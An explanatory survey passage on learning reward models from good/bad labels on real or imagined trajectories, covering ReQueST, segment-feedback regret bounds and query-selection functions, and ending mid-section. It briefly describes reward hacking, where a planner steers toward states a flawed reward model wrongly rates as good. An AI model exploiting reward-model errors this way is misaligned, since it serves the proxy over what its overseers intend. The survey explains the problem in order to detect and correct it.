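# Learning reward functions from yes-or-no feedback on queried trajectories in navigation and driving tasks

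## What it means to learn a reward function from labelled trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. Programmers usually write this rule by hand, which works well for a game with a points counter but badly for tasks like driving in city traffic, where few people could list in advance everything that should count as bad.

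One way around the problem is to show a labeller pieces of behaviour, ask them to mark each one good or bad, and fit a reward function to the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) places this among a family of methods now best known for training language models. Much of the groundwork, however, came from research on video games, simulated robots and toy navigation tasks.

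### A point, a goal and a trap

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method named ReQueST, gives a very small example. A point moves around a unit square that contains a goal region and a trap, and it should reach the goal without entering the trap.

The state is the point's position, given by two coordinates. The action is a velocity, capped at 0.01 per step, so crossing the square takes at least 100 steps. A transition is one step from a state, through an action, to the next state. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a contiguous part of a trajectory. The true reward function gives 1 for a transition that ends in the goal, −10 for one that ends in the trap and 0 for any other.

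The agent has no access to those numbers, so it has to use a reward model, a learned estimate of the reward function. Building that estimate takes a loop of five operations.

The loop starts with a query: some piece of behaviour that a labeller will judge. The labeller answers. In ReQueST the labeller looks at where a transition ends and files it as good, unsafe or neutral. The answer joins a growing dataset, and a classifier then trains on all of it, adjusting its weights to give the highest possible probability to the labels received so far. (Reddy and colleagues train four small neural networks and average their outputs. Disagreement among the four serves as a measure of uncertainty.)

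A classifier's output is a set of probabilities, and a planner needs a single number. The conversion is a weighted average:

predicted reward = p(good) × 1 + p(unsafe) × (−10) + p(neutral) × 0

Suppose the rewards are 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, and the classifier gives some spot a 70% chance of being good, 10% of being unsafe and 20% of being neutral. The predicted reward is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the agent is penalised for going there, even though the spot is seven times more likely to be good than unsafe. For a car-racing game in the same paper, Reddy and colleagues set the three values to 10, −1 and 0 so that the car would not drive too timidly. With those values, the same probabilities give a predicted reward of 6.9. The designer has to choose these values because the labels don't specify how much good should count against unsafe, and the choice can determine what the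 agent does.

Finally, the agent chooses actions by planning with a dynamics model, which predicts the next state. For the point, this model is one hand-written line that adds velocity to the old position to get the new one, with a little random noise. The planner searches over action sequences up to 500 steps long and adds up the predicted reward along each imagined path. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from wherever the point ends up. This is model-predictive control. Such a thorough search also tends to find the reward model's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly rates an empty corner as good, the planner steers the point there. This is reward hacking, in which behaviour scores highly on the reward model but the labeller would not call it good.

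Studies differ in when the agent acts in the task. In ReQueST, it does so only after the labelling has finished. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), practice and labelling happened at the same time. The agent practised against the current reward model while people judged clips of its practice, and their answers updated the reward model as the practice continued. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a reward model because deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could score by hand. In their experiments, the labellers judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

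### Four choices that tend to move together

Designing a study of reward learning from labelled trajectories involves choosing who gives the labels, what they judge, which answers they can give, and where the behaviour they judge comes from. These choices can in principle be varied one at a time, but several often differ between papers, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in results.

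The labeller may be a person or a script. A scripted labeller is a program that computes its answer from the task's known true reward; papers also call it an oracle, a simulated user or procedural feedback. Some papers don't make clear which they mean. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), for example, uses "evaluator" for either. A newer option is an AI model. In one set of experiments in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a Gemini model compared pairs of imagined trajectories against a written specification, and a majority vote over three queries decided each pair.

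The labeller may judge anything from a single step to an entire run. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) uses verdicts on a single action in a single state. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) allow one verdict per complete run, arguing that people can more easily call a whole drive good or bad than score every moment of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) treats these as the two ends of one scale. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, longer pieces give the labeller more context and less work, but the learner must then work out which steps earned the label.

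Learning from a segment's label also requires a rule relating that label to the individual steps, and these rules differ more than the shared vocabulary suggests. Chirra and colleagues tell the evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, average the step rewards over a 50-step segment and use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to convert the average into the probability of a "good" label. If the point spends one step of a 50-step segment in the trap and twenty in the goal, the first rule labels the segment unsafe. Under the second rule, the true rewards average +0.2, so "good" is the more likely label, at about 55%.

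The answer format is the choice with the most confusing names. A binary label marks a single piece of behaviour as good or bad, or as safe or unsafe. A three-way label, as ReQueST uses, adds neutral. A pairwise comparison says which of two pieces is better, though Christiano and colleagues also let people answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. A numerical rating places behaviour on a scale, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates ratings from 1 to 10. The richest of these formats is the reward sketch, a curve that a person draws along a video to give every frame a value. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses sketches to apply ReQueST in 3D.

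Finally, the queried trajectories may come from real runs or from a dynamics model. A run counts as real if the agent or someone else acted in the task environment, even if that environment is a simulation. The distinction matters most for dangerous states such as the trap. If queries come only from real runs, nobody can label a visit to the trap until something has entered it. With a dynamics model, the labeller can judge a simulated visit instead, provided the model represents the trap accurately enough.

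| Study | Who answers | What the labeller judges | Allowed answers | Source of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | People, with a script for comparison | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | One is better, equal, cannot compare | Agent's own runs |
| Reddy and colleagues | Script | Single transitions | Good, unsafe, neutral | Imagined |
| Rahtz and colleagues | People | Each frame of a 50-frame clip | Sketched value from −1 to 1 | Imagined |
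| Chirra and colleagues | Person or script, by design | Segments of adjustable length | Safe, unsafe | Agent's own runs |
| Kim and colleagues | Script | Segments of 50 steps | Good, bad | Recorded runs |

The ReQueST paper used a script to label trajectories, while its 3D successor used people. The main answer format also changed, from three classes to a continuous curve, so comparing the two papers cannot isolate the effect of using people.

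### Why a script so often plays the labeller

Human feedback is slow to collect. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and a single experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time. A script answers immediately and for free, and it gives the same answers when another laboratory reruns the experiment. Metz and colleagues chose simulated feedback for scale and reproducibility. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give another reason in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons. Unlike a person's answers, a script's answers come from a known true reward, so researchers can check how much of that reward the trained agent collects.

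For the point in the square, a three-line script labels each new position "good" if it lies inside the goal, "unsafe" if it lies inside the trap, and "neutral" otherwise. Its labels are always correct and consistent, however many it gives. This seems a sensible way to start testing whether an algorithm works at all, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments run under ideal assumptions.

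The script is an idealised labeller, most obviously because it makes no errors. A less obvious idealisation is that its answer is a fixed function of what is displayed. It gives the same transition the same label regardless of what came before, who is asking, or how well the agent has been doing lately.

People do not always behave like that. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square, quickly and without stepping on green cells. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well for two episodes, depending on the group. In the third episode it always took the passable route, which avoids the green cells but wastes steps. Every participant rated the same first move in that episode on a slider from −50 to 50. The average rating was positive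 among people who had watched a bad dog (+9.8), but negative among those who had watched a passable one (−18.3) or a good one (−10.8). These participants were acting as trainers and had heard beforehand how good their dog was. Someone labelling shuffled clips of an unfamiliar agent has less history to react to, so the effect may well be smaller there, but no script of the kind above would show it.

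Adding noise to a script does not remove this second assumption. Lee and colleagues built simulated teachers with deliberate faults, including one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and one that puts too much weight on the end of a clip. These teachers are useful stress tests, but each answer still depends only on the two clips being compared and on chance.

A scripted labeller works only if somebody has already written down the true reward, so it can only test these methods on tasks that do not need them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would be useful in practice where no such reward function exists to check against.

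### What "binary" means

The original ReQueST reward model was learned from labels with three classes, generated by a procedural reward function. Rahtz and colleagues (2022) describe these labels as "binary feedback generated by a procedural reward function", which is wrong about "binary" in the ordinary sense of the word. They list all three classes when they describe a baseline that uses the older kind of label.

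The feedback can still be described as yes-or-no, because two yes-or-no questions about each transition, "is it good?" and "is it unsafe?", produce the same three classes. A transition is good if the answers are yes and no, unsafe if they are no and yes, and neutral if both are no. Both answers cannot be yes as long as the goal and the trap do not overlap. If g and u are the two answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the transition's reward is g − 10u.

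The agent needs answers to both questions, however. If the labeller is asked only "is it unsafe?", the goal and the empty floor get the same answer, and the agent has no reason to head for the goal. Chirra and colleagues can use safe-or-unsafe labels alone because they assume that the task reward is already known and learn only the safety cost. With only "is it good?", the trap gets the same answer as the empty floor, so the agent isn't penalized for taking a shortcut through the trap. Outside a toy world, both answers may also be yes. A car can reach a new stretch of road and clip the verge at the same moment, and with a three-way label the labeller has to leave out one of these facts.

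"Binary" is also commonly used for pairwise comparisons. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses "binary human feedback" to mean a choice between two states or segments, recorded as 1 or 0. Kim and colleagues, however, use "binary preference labels" to mean good-or-bad verdicts on single segments. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish the two uses as "binary trajectory comparisons" and "binary critique".

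The difference is more than one of naming. The usual model of a comparison, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a labeller prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 as

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two. Only the gap between the totals enters the formula. Add 100 to both and every predicted answer stays the same, so a comparison cannot say where acceptable behaviour begins. Show a labeller two paths through the trap, one that spends three steps inside and one that spends thirty, and the comparison correctly favours the shorter visit. A safe-or-unsafe label would reject both paths, and would give no hint that one was worse.

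## What theory says a yes-or-no label can reveal

If a labeller rejects every path through the trap, the agent cannot learn from the labels which of those paths is worse, however many labels it collects. Most of the theory on yes-or-no labels avoids this problem by assuming a slightly inconsistent labeller who calls better behaviour "good" more often. The frequency of "good" labels then indicates how good the behaviour was.

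### One label per episode

Chatterji and colleagues study an agent that acts for H steps, gets one label for the whole episode and then starts again. A known function φ turns each trajectory τ into a list of d numbers called features, which might record what the agent did in each state at each step. An unknown list of weights w turns those features into a score, w·φ(τ), and the label is random:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(τ)))

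The sigmoid curve gives the probability that the labeller says "good" to a trajectory with a given score. That probability is 50% at a score of 0, about 88% at 2, and about 12% at −2. Each extra point multiplies the odds of "good" by e, or about 2.7. If the features are sums over steps, the score is the total of the step rewards.

The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, fixed weights whose length is at most a known number B, and features of length at most 1, so every score lies between −B and B. They assume the agent knows φ but has to learn how its actions change the state.

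The measure of success is regret. Let V* be the probability of a "good" label under the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the probabilities under the policies that the agent uses in episodes 1, 2 and so on. The regret over N episodes is

R(N) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_N)

Regret is the expected number of "good" labels that the agent misses because it has to learn. An agent that never improves has regret proportional to the number of episodes, N. If regret grows more slowly than N, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

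Maximising the chance of a "good" label isn't the same as maximising the score. Suppose that at the last step an agent can either stop or take a fair gamble that adds or subtracts 2 points. At a score of −3, gambling instead of stopping raises the chance of "good" from 5% to 14%, but at +3 it lowers the chance from 95% to 86%. The right action depends on the score so far, so the best policy may need a record of the whole episode.

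In each episode, the algorithm fits the weights w to all the labels so far by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, and estimates the dynamics by counting where each action led. It adds two bonuses to the predicted probability of a "good" label, one for unfamiliar features and one for rarely tried actions. It then runs the policy with the highest total and collects a new label. The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, the best policy's total is never below its true probability of "good". The policy that runs therefore either does well or visits features or actions on which there was little data.

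Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with N, Chatterji and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most

√N × [ H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd) × (d³ + B^1.5) ]

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The √N is good news, since it means that four times as many episodes halve the average loss. The κ is less welcome. It is the inverse of the sigmoid's slope at the flattest point that a score can reach, and it grows like exp(B).

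Finding the highest-rated policy may also be computationally impractical. A faster version has regret that grows as N^(2/3), but it requires features that add up over steps and an environment where the agent can explore every direction in feature space.

Chatterji and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a 10-by-15 grid. A script labelled each 30-step run 1 if the agent spent the last three steps at or next to a goal, and 0 otherwise. A neural-network policy learned to reach the goal from these labels alone. However, they trained it with an ordinary policy-gradient method instead of either algorithm they had analysed, and the script followed a fixed rule instead of a sigmoid, so the experiment supports the use of yes-or-no labels more than it supports the bound.

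### Why a long segment reveals so little

Statisticians measure what one answer reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For a yes-or-no answer that follows a sigmoid, the Fisher information about the score x equals the slope of the curve at x, and the inverse of that slope is

exp(x) + exp(−x) + 2

Estimating the score with a standard error of one point takes roughly 4 yes-or-no answers at x = 0. As x moves away from 0 in either direction, the curve flattens and the number of answers needed grows exponentially.

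Suppose an episode has 10 steps, each worth a reward of at most 1. If one label covers the whole episode, the score can be as high as 10, where the inverse slope of the logistic function is about 22,000. If five labels cover two steps each, each score is at most 2, where the inverse slope is about 9.5.

| Labels per episode | Steps per label | Largest score | Inverse slope there | "Good" if every step earns 1 | "Good" if one step earns 0 |
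|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 22,028 | 99.995% | 99.988% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 150 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.1 | 73% | 50% |

As the last two columns show, with one label per episode, a flawless run and a run with one wasted step both get "good" practically every time, and it would take tens of thousands of labels to detect the difference. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the totals differ by 1 point, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the labeller prefers the flawless run 73% of the time.

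How much the curve's flatness matters depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is a high chance of a "good" label, as in Chatterji and colleagues' regret, missing the difference between 99.995% and 99.988% barely matters. But an agent meant to earn a high total reward loses a full point per episode and may never detect the loss. Flatness at the bottom of the curve hinders both goals, because a beginner whose attempts all score around −10 gets a "bad" label each time, with almost no information about which attempt was the least bad.

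### Cutting the episode into segments

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* studies how regret changes when the labeller judges each of m equal segments of an episode separately. The probability that a segment is labelled "good" is a sigmoid of its total reward. The aim is to maximize total reward, so regret now counts lost reward instead of lost "good" labels. This makes planning easier, because the best policy no longer has to depend on the past.

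The algorithm uses Thompson sampling. It fits the step rewards to the labels, adds random noise that is largest where the data are thinnest, and plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones. If r is the largest possible step reward, the upper bound on the algorithm's regret contains the factor exp(Hr/2m), which is essentially the square root of the inverse slope. A lower bound that applies to any algorithm has nearly the same exponential factor, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. The proof of the lower bound uses a case much like the table's top row. A good action leads to maximal reward for the rest of the episode, a slightly worse action leads to slightly less, and both produce "good" labels nearly every time.

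If the labeller instead reports the sum of the rewards in each segment, with some noise, the best achievable regret grows as √(HN), and m drops out except in logarithms. More segments give more readings, but each reading covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel when only the episode's total matters. The high regret with whole-episode yes-or-no labels therefore comes from converting a long episode's total reward into the probability of a yes using a curve that is flat at both ends, not from the episode's length alone.

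The experiments agree with the theory in direction. In the test with binary labels, which had 9 states, 5 actions, 100-step episodes and step rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, regret over 30,000 episodes fell steeply as the number of segments rose from 1 to 100. With summed rewards, on a smaller problem and over 1,000 episodes, regret barely changed. The exponent is harder to check with these experiments. Going from 20 labels per episode to one raises exp(Hr/2m) from about 3.5 to about 7 × 10¹⁰, but no episode in the binary-label test can lose more than 100 points. The lower bound also applies only after a number of episodes that grows exponentially with segment length. With one label per episode, that number would be more than 10²¹ in this test.

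A table with one reward per state and action is impractical for a car with a camera. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the table with d known features and assume that both the reward and the dynamics are linear in them. The bounds then no longer depend on the number of states, but the contrast between binary labels and sums remains. With known dynamics, the lower bound on regret for binary labels is proportional to exp(Hr/2m) × d√(Nm), while the regret for sums grows as d√(HN). Learning the dynamics adds a term that contains no exponential.

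Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trajectory, after seeing the trajectory but before seeing any labels. Each segment then adds its own inverse slope to the bound, and long segments dominate. Five segments of two steps add about 48, whereas one segment of six steps and four of one step add about 426. Equal lengths are best under this analysis, and they also gave the lowest regret in the experiments. It is still an open question whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal cuts. People may well prefer unequal segments, because *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* suggests that annotators could judge events such as a car passing through an intersection or parking, and these events vary in length. The bounds don't account for how hard a segment is to judge.

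These results also count episodes rather than labels, and more segments per episode means more labels. When a person's time is scarce, it is fairer to compare segment lengths using the same number of labels. If we divide Liu and colleagues' lower bound by the number of episodes and hold the total number of labels constant, the average loss is proportional to m × exp(Hr/2m). For the 10-step example, this is about 148 with one label per episode, 24 with two, 14 with five and 16 with ten. These are worst-case figures with unknown constants, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that shorter segments still help when the number of labels is fixed, and that cutting episodes down to single steps may not be worth it.

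### More than two answers

A labeller could also give the whole episode a grade. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, allow L grades, from 0 to L − 1. Each grade i has its own unknown weights wᵢ, and its probability is

P(grade i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / [exp(w₀·φ(τ)) + … + exp(w_{L−1}·φ(τ))]

The agent tries to maximise the expected grade. With two grades, this reduces to Chatterji and colleagues' model. With more, the labeller can distinguish behaviour that would get the same yes-or-no label. In the test environment, an 8-by-8 grid, the agent had to collect three coins, reach a goal and avoid a danger cell. A run with two coins and a run with none would get the same label if it marked only complete success, but they get different grades on a four-level scale. A four-level grade can carry at most two bits, compared with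 one for a binary label.

The theory does not show that the agent learns faster as a result. The regret bound for known dynamics grows roughly as √N, as it does for binary labels, but it also rises with L, partly because the grades run up to L − 1, which changes the units. It also grows with B as exp(8B), whereas √κ for binary labels grows only like exp(B/2). The theorem assumes that the data can determine every weight. No data can, because adding the same numbers to the weights of every grade leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the bound as stated is infinite. The usual fix would be to require the weights to sum to zero across grades.

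In the experiments, agents learned from grades on four-level and six-level scales over 6,000 episodes. A script produced the grades from a fitted version of the model. When Elahi and colleagues replaced some grades with random ones, the agents learned more slowly but still learned. They report no run with binary labels, so the case for using more than two levels rests so far on an argument about expressiveness, and the gain has not been measured.

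### Where the assumptions may fail

All of this relies on knowing how the labeller's answers vary with the score. If a labeller knows exactly which drives are acceptable but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, a barely acceptable drive and a superb one both get "good" in 90% of cases, and a logistic model gives both a score of about 2.2. If the labels come from a script that never errs, and some set of weights separates the good trajectories from the bad ones perfectly, larger weights always fit better. Only the penalty stops them from growing, so the size of the learned scores depends more on the penalty than on the labels.

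*Sign-SZPO* (2025) drops the assumption of a known curve for pairwise comparisons and requires only that preference rises with reward. Under a similarly weak assumption, labels on single trajectories could still rank two trajectories if the labeller judged each one many times, because the better one would get more "good" answers. The labels would not show how far apart the two rewards are.

The exponential growth in labels needed for longer segments depends on the bounds' assumption that labellers respond to a segment's total reward. Kim and colleagues instead assume that labellers respond to the average step reward, which their model puts into the sigmoid. With an average, the score in the 10-step example is at most 1, and would stay so for longer segments, but each of the 10 steps moves it by only a tenth of a point. Estimating one step's reward to within a point, with the others known,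 would then take about 500 labels on flawless episodes instead of 22,000. None of these papers tests which assumption describes real labellers better.

Adding up the rewards from each step may also be the wrong rule. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) considers an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. If each recording comes with one noisy number whose average is the total reward, the agent needs on the order of H⁴/ε² recordings to get within ε of the best policy. That is a factor of H more than the known lower bound with a reward at every step, H³/ε². But if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any method may need on the order of 2^H recordings, even when the dynamics are deterministic and the recordings cover every relevant action. The agent's task is then like learning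 the code of a combination lock from recordings of random attempts, nearly all of which fail.

Safety labels can have this all-or-nothing form, as with Chirra and colleagues' rule that one unsafe state makes a segment unsafe. Such labels can still be useful if most steps are safe, because many segments will then be labeled "safe", and each of those labels means that every step in the segment is safe. The exponential case arises when almost no recording is free of mistakes.

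Finally, the weights stay fixed from the first episode to the last. The people who rated MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog did not keep to a fixed standard. If standards rise as the agent improves, early and late labels describe different reward functions, and a model that pools them may fit neither. Random errors like those Elahi and colleagues added are much easier to average out than this kind of change.

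### Neural reward models and invented queries

The reward models in the navigation and driving experiments are mostly neural networks, and bounds for tables or fixed linear features do not extend to them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest result. It allows any class of reward functions that is not too complex and contains a good approximation to the true reward. It assumes a numerical label whose average equals the total reward, so the sigmoid's flatness does not affect the bound. The number of episodes needed grows as H³/ε² times measures of how complex the function classes are and how varied the reachable states are.

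Chen and colleagues also show that short trajectories don't guarantee easy learning when the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters. In one family of two-step problems with known dynamics, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the agent sees only the total reward, but the same problems are easy if it sees the reward at each step. They also show that fitting a reward model first and then planning optimistically with it can fail completely, because the agent can get stuck behaving in ways that never produce the data that would correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the estimate of future reward together. Methods such as ReQueST do fit the reward model separately, but the failure requires an agent that can get labels only for what it actually does.

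In all of this work, every label belongs to a trajectory that somebody or something carried out, and for an agent that learns by acting, each bad trajectory adds to its regret. An agent that composes its queries with a dynamics model can have an imagined crash judged without crashing. The relevant measures for it are therefore how many labels it needs before it can act well and how far errors in the dynamics model mislead it or the labeller, rather than regret during labelling. The slope calculation still applies, because it depends only on the score of the behaviour shown. Under the sigmoid model, an answer is most informative when "good" and "bad" are equally likely, and an agent that invents its own queries can aim for such cases. None of these papers works out how many labels that would save.

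## How ReQueST chooses which imagined trajectories to ask about

ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", treats choosing a query as a search problem. It scores an imagined trajectory by how useful a label for it would probably be, then adjusts the trajectory to raise the score. Reddy and colleagues, who presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, call the resulting queries "what if?" questions about the agent's behaviour.

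### From recorded behaviour to a deployed agent

ReQueST starts from recordings of how the environment responds to actions. These recordings are off-policy data, meaning the behaviour in them need not resemble what the agent will eventually do. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), a plain-language account of the method, gives random trajectories and safe expert demonstrations as two possible sources. Nobody has to label this data, because ReQueST uses it only to learn what can happen in the environment.

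Two models come out of it. One gives the probability p(s₀) of starting in any particular state, and the other, the dynamics model, gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. Multiplied together, they say how plausible a whole trajectory τ is:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

In the Car Racing video game, the states are images, so another network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The dynamics model predicts the next list, and a decoder turns the predicted lists back into images that a labeller could watch.

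The labelling stage then runs in rounds. In each round, ReQueST searches for imagined trajectories that score highly on an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful a label would be. It has four such functions, and each produces a different kind of query. The labeller classifies every transition in the chosen trajectories. ReQueST retrains its classifiers on these labels, then uses the classifiers to help score the next round's candidates.

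The loop ends when the user is satisfied with the reward model, and the agent then acts by model-predictive control. DeepMind prefers this kind of planning to trial-and-error methods such as Q-learning because a planner can use the dynamics model to detect an unsafe state before reaching it.

### How the class values set the agent's caution

To predict the reward R̂(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′, the reward model multiplies the classifiers' average probability for each class by that class's fixed value and adds up the results. For example, a transition with probabilities of 0.8 for good and 0.1 for unsafe gets a predicted reward of −0.2 with the navigation values (1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral) and 7.9 with the Car Racing values (10, −1 and 0).

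In navigation, a transition has positive predicted reward only if it is more than ten times as likely to be good as unsafe. In Car Racing, it only has to be more than a tenth as likely to be good as unsafe, so the highest acceptable ratio of unsafe to good probability is a hundred times higher.

Even the cautious setting does not forbid anything. The planner adds up rewards, so one certain step in the trap cancels ten certain steps in the goal. If a shortcut passes through the trap for one step and brings the point to the goal more than ten steps sooner, a planner that counts every step in the goal should take it. More labels would not change this, because the shortcut would have the higher total reward even under a perfectly accurate reward model.

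### Why the best query cannot be computed

In principle there is a right way to score a query, known as its value of information. A label is worth having only if it leads the agent to act better, so the value of a query is the improvement in the agent's expected total reward from learning the answer. Write V(D) for the highest total reward that the agent can expect, given the labelled data D. Before hearing the answer y to a query q, the agent can only average over what it might be:

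value of q = Σ_y P(y | q, D) × V(D with y added) − V(D)

Computing this exactly is infeasible except in toy problems. A trajectory with 50 transitions and three possible labels for each has 3⁵⁰ possible answers, or about 7 × 10²³. Evaluating V for one of them requires retraining the reward model and planning again from scratch. Sampling a few likely answers would reduce the work, but each sample would still require retraining and replanning, and the search has to score many candidate trajectories before choosing one.

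The formula also requires a reliable probability for each answer, and calculating one requires a probability distribution over all the reward functions the labeller might have in mind. Four neural networks approximate that distribution only crudely. Reddy and colleagues therefore use "tractable proxies for the value of information", which can be computed directly from the current classifiers and the data collected so far.

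### Four acquisition functions

**Uncertainty.** The first function looks for transitions on which the classifiers disagree. If pᵢ is the set of class probabilities from classifier i, p̄ is the average over all m classifiers, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, then

J_u(τ) = Σ over transitions in τ of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

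where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p(c) × ln(p(c) / q(c)).

In a simplified example with only two possible labels, two of the four classifiers give a transition a 0.9 probability of being "unsafe" and the other two give it 0.1. The average is 0.5. Each classifier's divergence from that average is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37, so the disagreement score is also about 0.37 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). If all four classifiers gave 0.5, the average would be the same but the score would be zero.

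A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean either that the classifiers had too little training data on similar cases, or that they had plenty and labellers split evenly on them. Another label helps much more in the first case, which is also where the classifiers tend to disagree.

**High predicted reward.** The second function is simply the total that the planner would try to maximise:

J₊(τ) = Σ over transitions in τ of R̂(s, a, s′)

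ReQueST looks for trajectories with high predicted reward to catch reward hacking. The search finds states that the classifiers wrongly rate as good, and the labeller's answers correct the next reward model before any agent acts on the mistake. It can also catch mistakes that all four classifiers share, which the disagreement score misses.

**Low predicted reward.** The third function, J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ), favors imagined trajectories through the states that the reward model currently rates as worst. Some of these states will be unsafe, which gives the classifiers examples of a class that ordinary driving or wandering may rarely produce. Others will turn out to be harmless, and correcting their predicted rewards is just as useful, because a planner would otherwise avoid those states and never collect the data that would reveal the error.

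**Novelty.** The last function ignores predictions altogether and favours trajectories unlike those already in the labelled data D:

J_n(τ) = −(1/|D|) Σ over τ′ in D of exp(−d(τ, τ′))

Here |D| is the number of labelled trajectories and d is a distance between two trajectories. An exact copy of a labelled trajectory contributes −1 to the sum, while one at a distance of 5 contributes less than 0.01 in size, so there is almost nothing to gain by going further away still. Novelty covers for a weakness of small ensembles, which can agree confidently, and wrongly, about places that none of their training data came from. (Chirra and colleagues' later work on safe-or-unsafe labels also uses novelty to decide what to show the evaluator.)

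DeepMind shows what each function produces in Car Racing once the reward model is fully trained. Maximising uncertainty makes the car drive to the edge of the road and slow down. Maximising predicted reward makes it drive normally, including around a turn, and minimising predicted reward makes it leave the road as fast as possible. Maximising novelty makes the car stay still. This may well be unlike anything in the labelled data, but a labeller probably doesn't need to see much of it.

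### Reducing uncertainty that matters

The disagreement score measures uncertainty about rewards, even when that uncertainty has no bearing on what the agent should do. This limitation is more basic than the size of the ensemble. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid. The robot can ask for ratings of a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, but has only four moves. The two routes that might be best both pick up the cherry and miss the pear, and differ only in whether they also get the apple or the corn. Two queries, about the apple and the corn, are therefore enough, while a method that tries to learn every reward equally well uses four.

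A policy's expected total reward is f·r, where r lists the reward of each state and f lists how often the policy is expected to visit it. The difference between two policies is (f₁ − f₂)·r, so states that both policies visit equally often don't affect it. Lindner and colleagues draw reward functions from the current belief, find a good policy for each, and pick the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. They then choose the query expected to give the most information about that difference.

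This is closer to the value of information than disagreement alone is, but it is still an approximation. Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly for information about which policy is best, but that would require a probability for every possible policy. It would also use queries to choose between policies that are about equally good.

Their method assumes that the agent can easily interact with the environment, an assumption ReQueST is designed to avoid. A good enough dynamics model could supply imagined visits instead. ReQueST gets part of the same benefit from its high-reward queries, which concentrate on places where the planner would tend to go. However, it has no equivalent of their comparison between two promising plans, and its uncertainty queries can still involve places that no sensible route would pass through.

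Information-based selection may not always beat random selection. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested selection by mutual information, a close relative of the disagreement score, in simulations with pairwise comparisons. In one test, this method needed 563 queries to reduce the error to 10%, while random selection needed 958. But its advantage disappeared as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random selection. The setting differs from ReQueST's in several ways, so these results don't refute ReQueST's selection method, but they do suggest that the disagreement score's success in a two-dimensional square is weak evidence of how well it would work with images.

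### Realism against informativeness

A search that maximised an acquisition function and nothing else would soon produce nonsense. The most uncertain "trajectory" might be one in which the point jumps from one end of the square to the other, or a sequence of images that no racing game could display. ReQueST therefore adds a term for plausibility:

choose τ to maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

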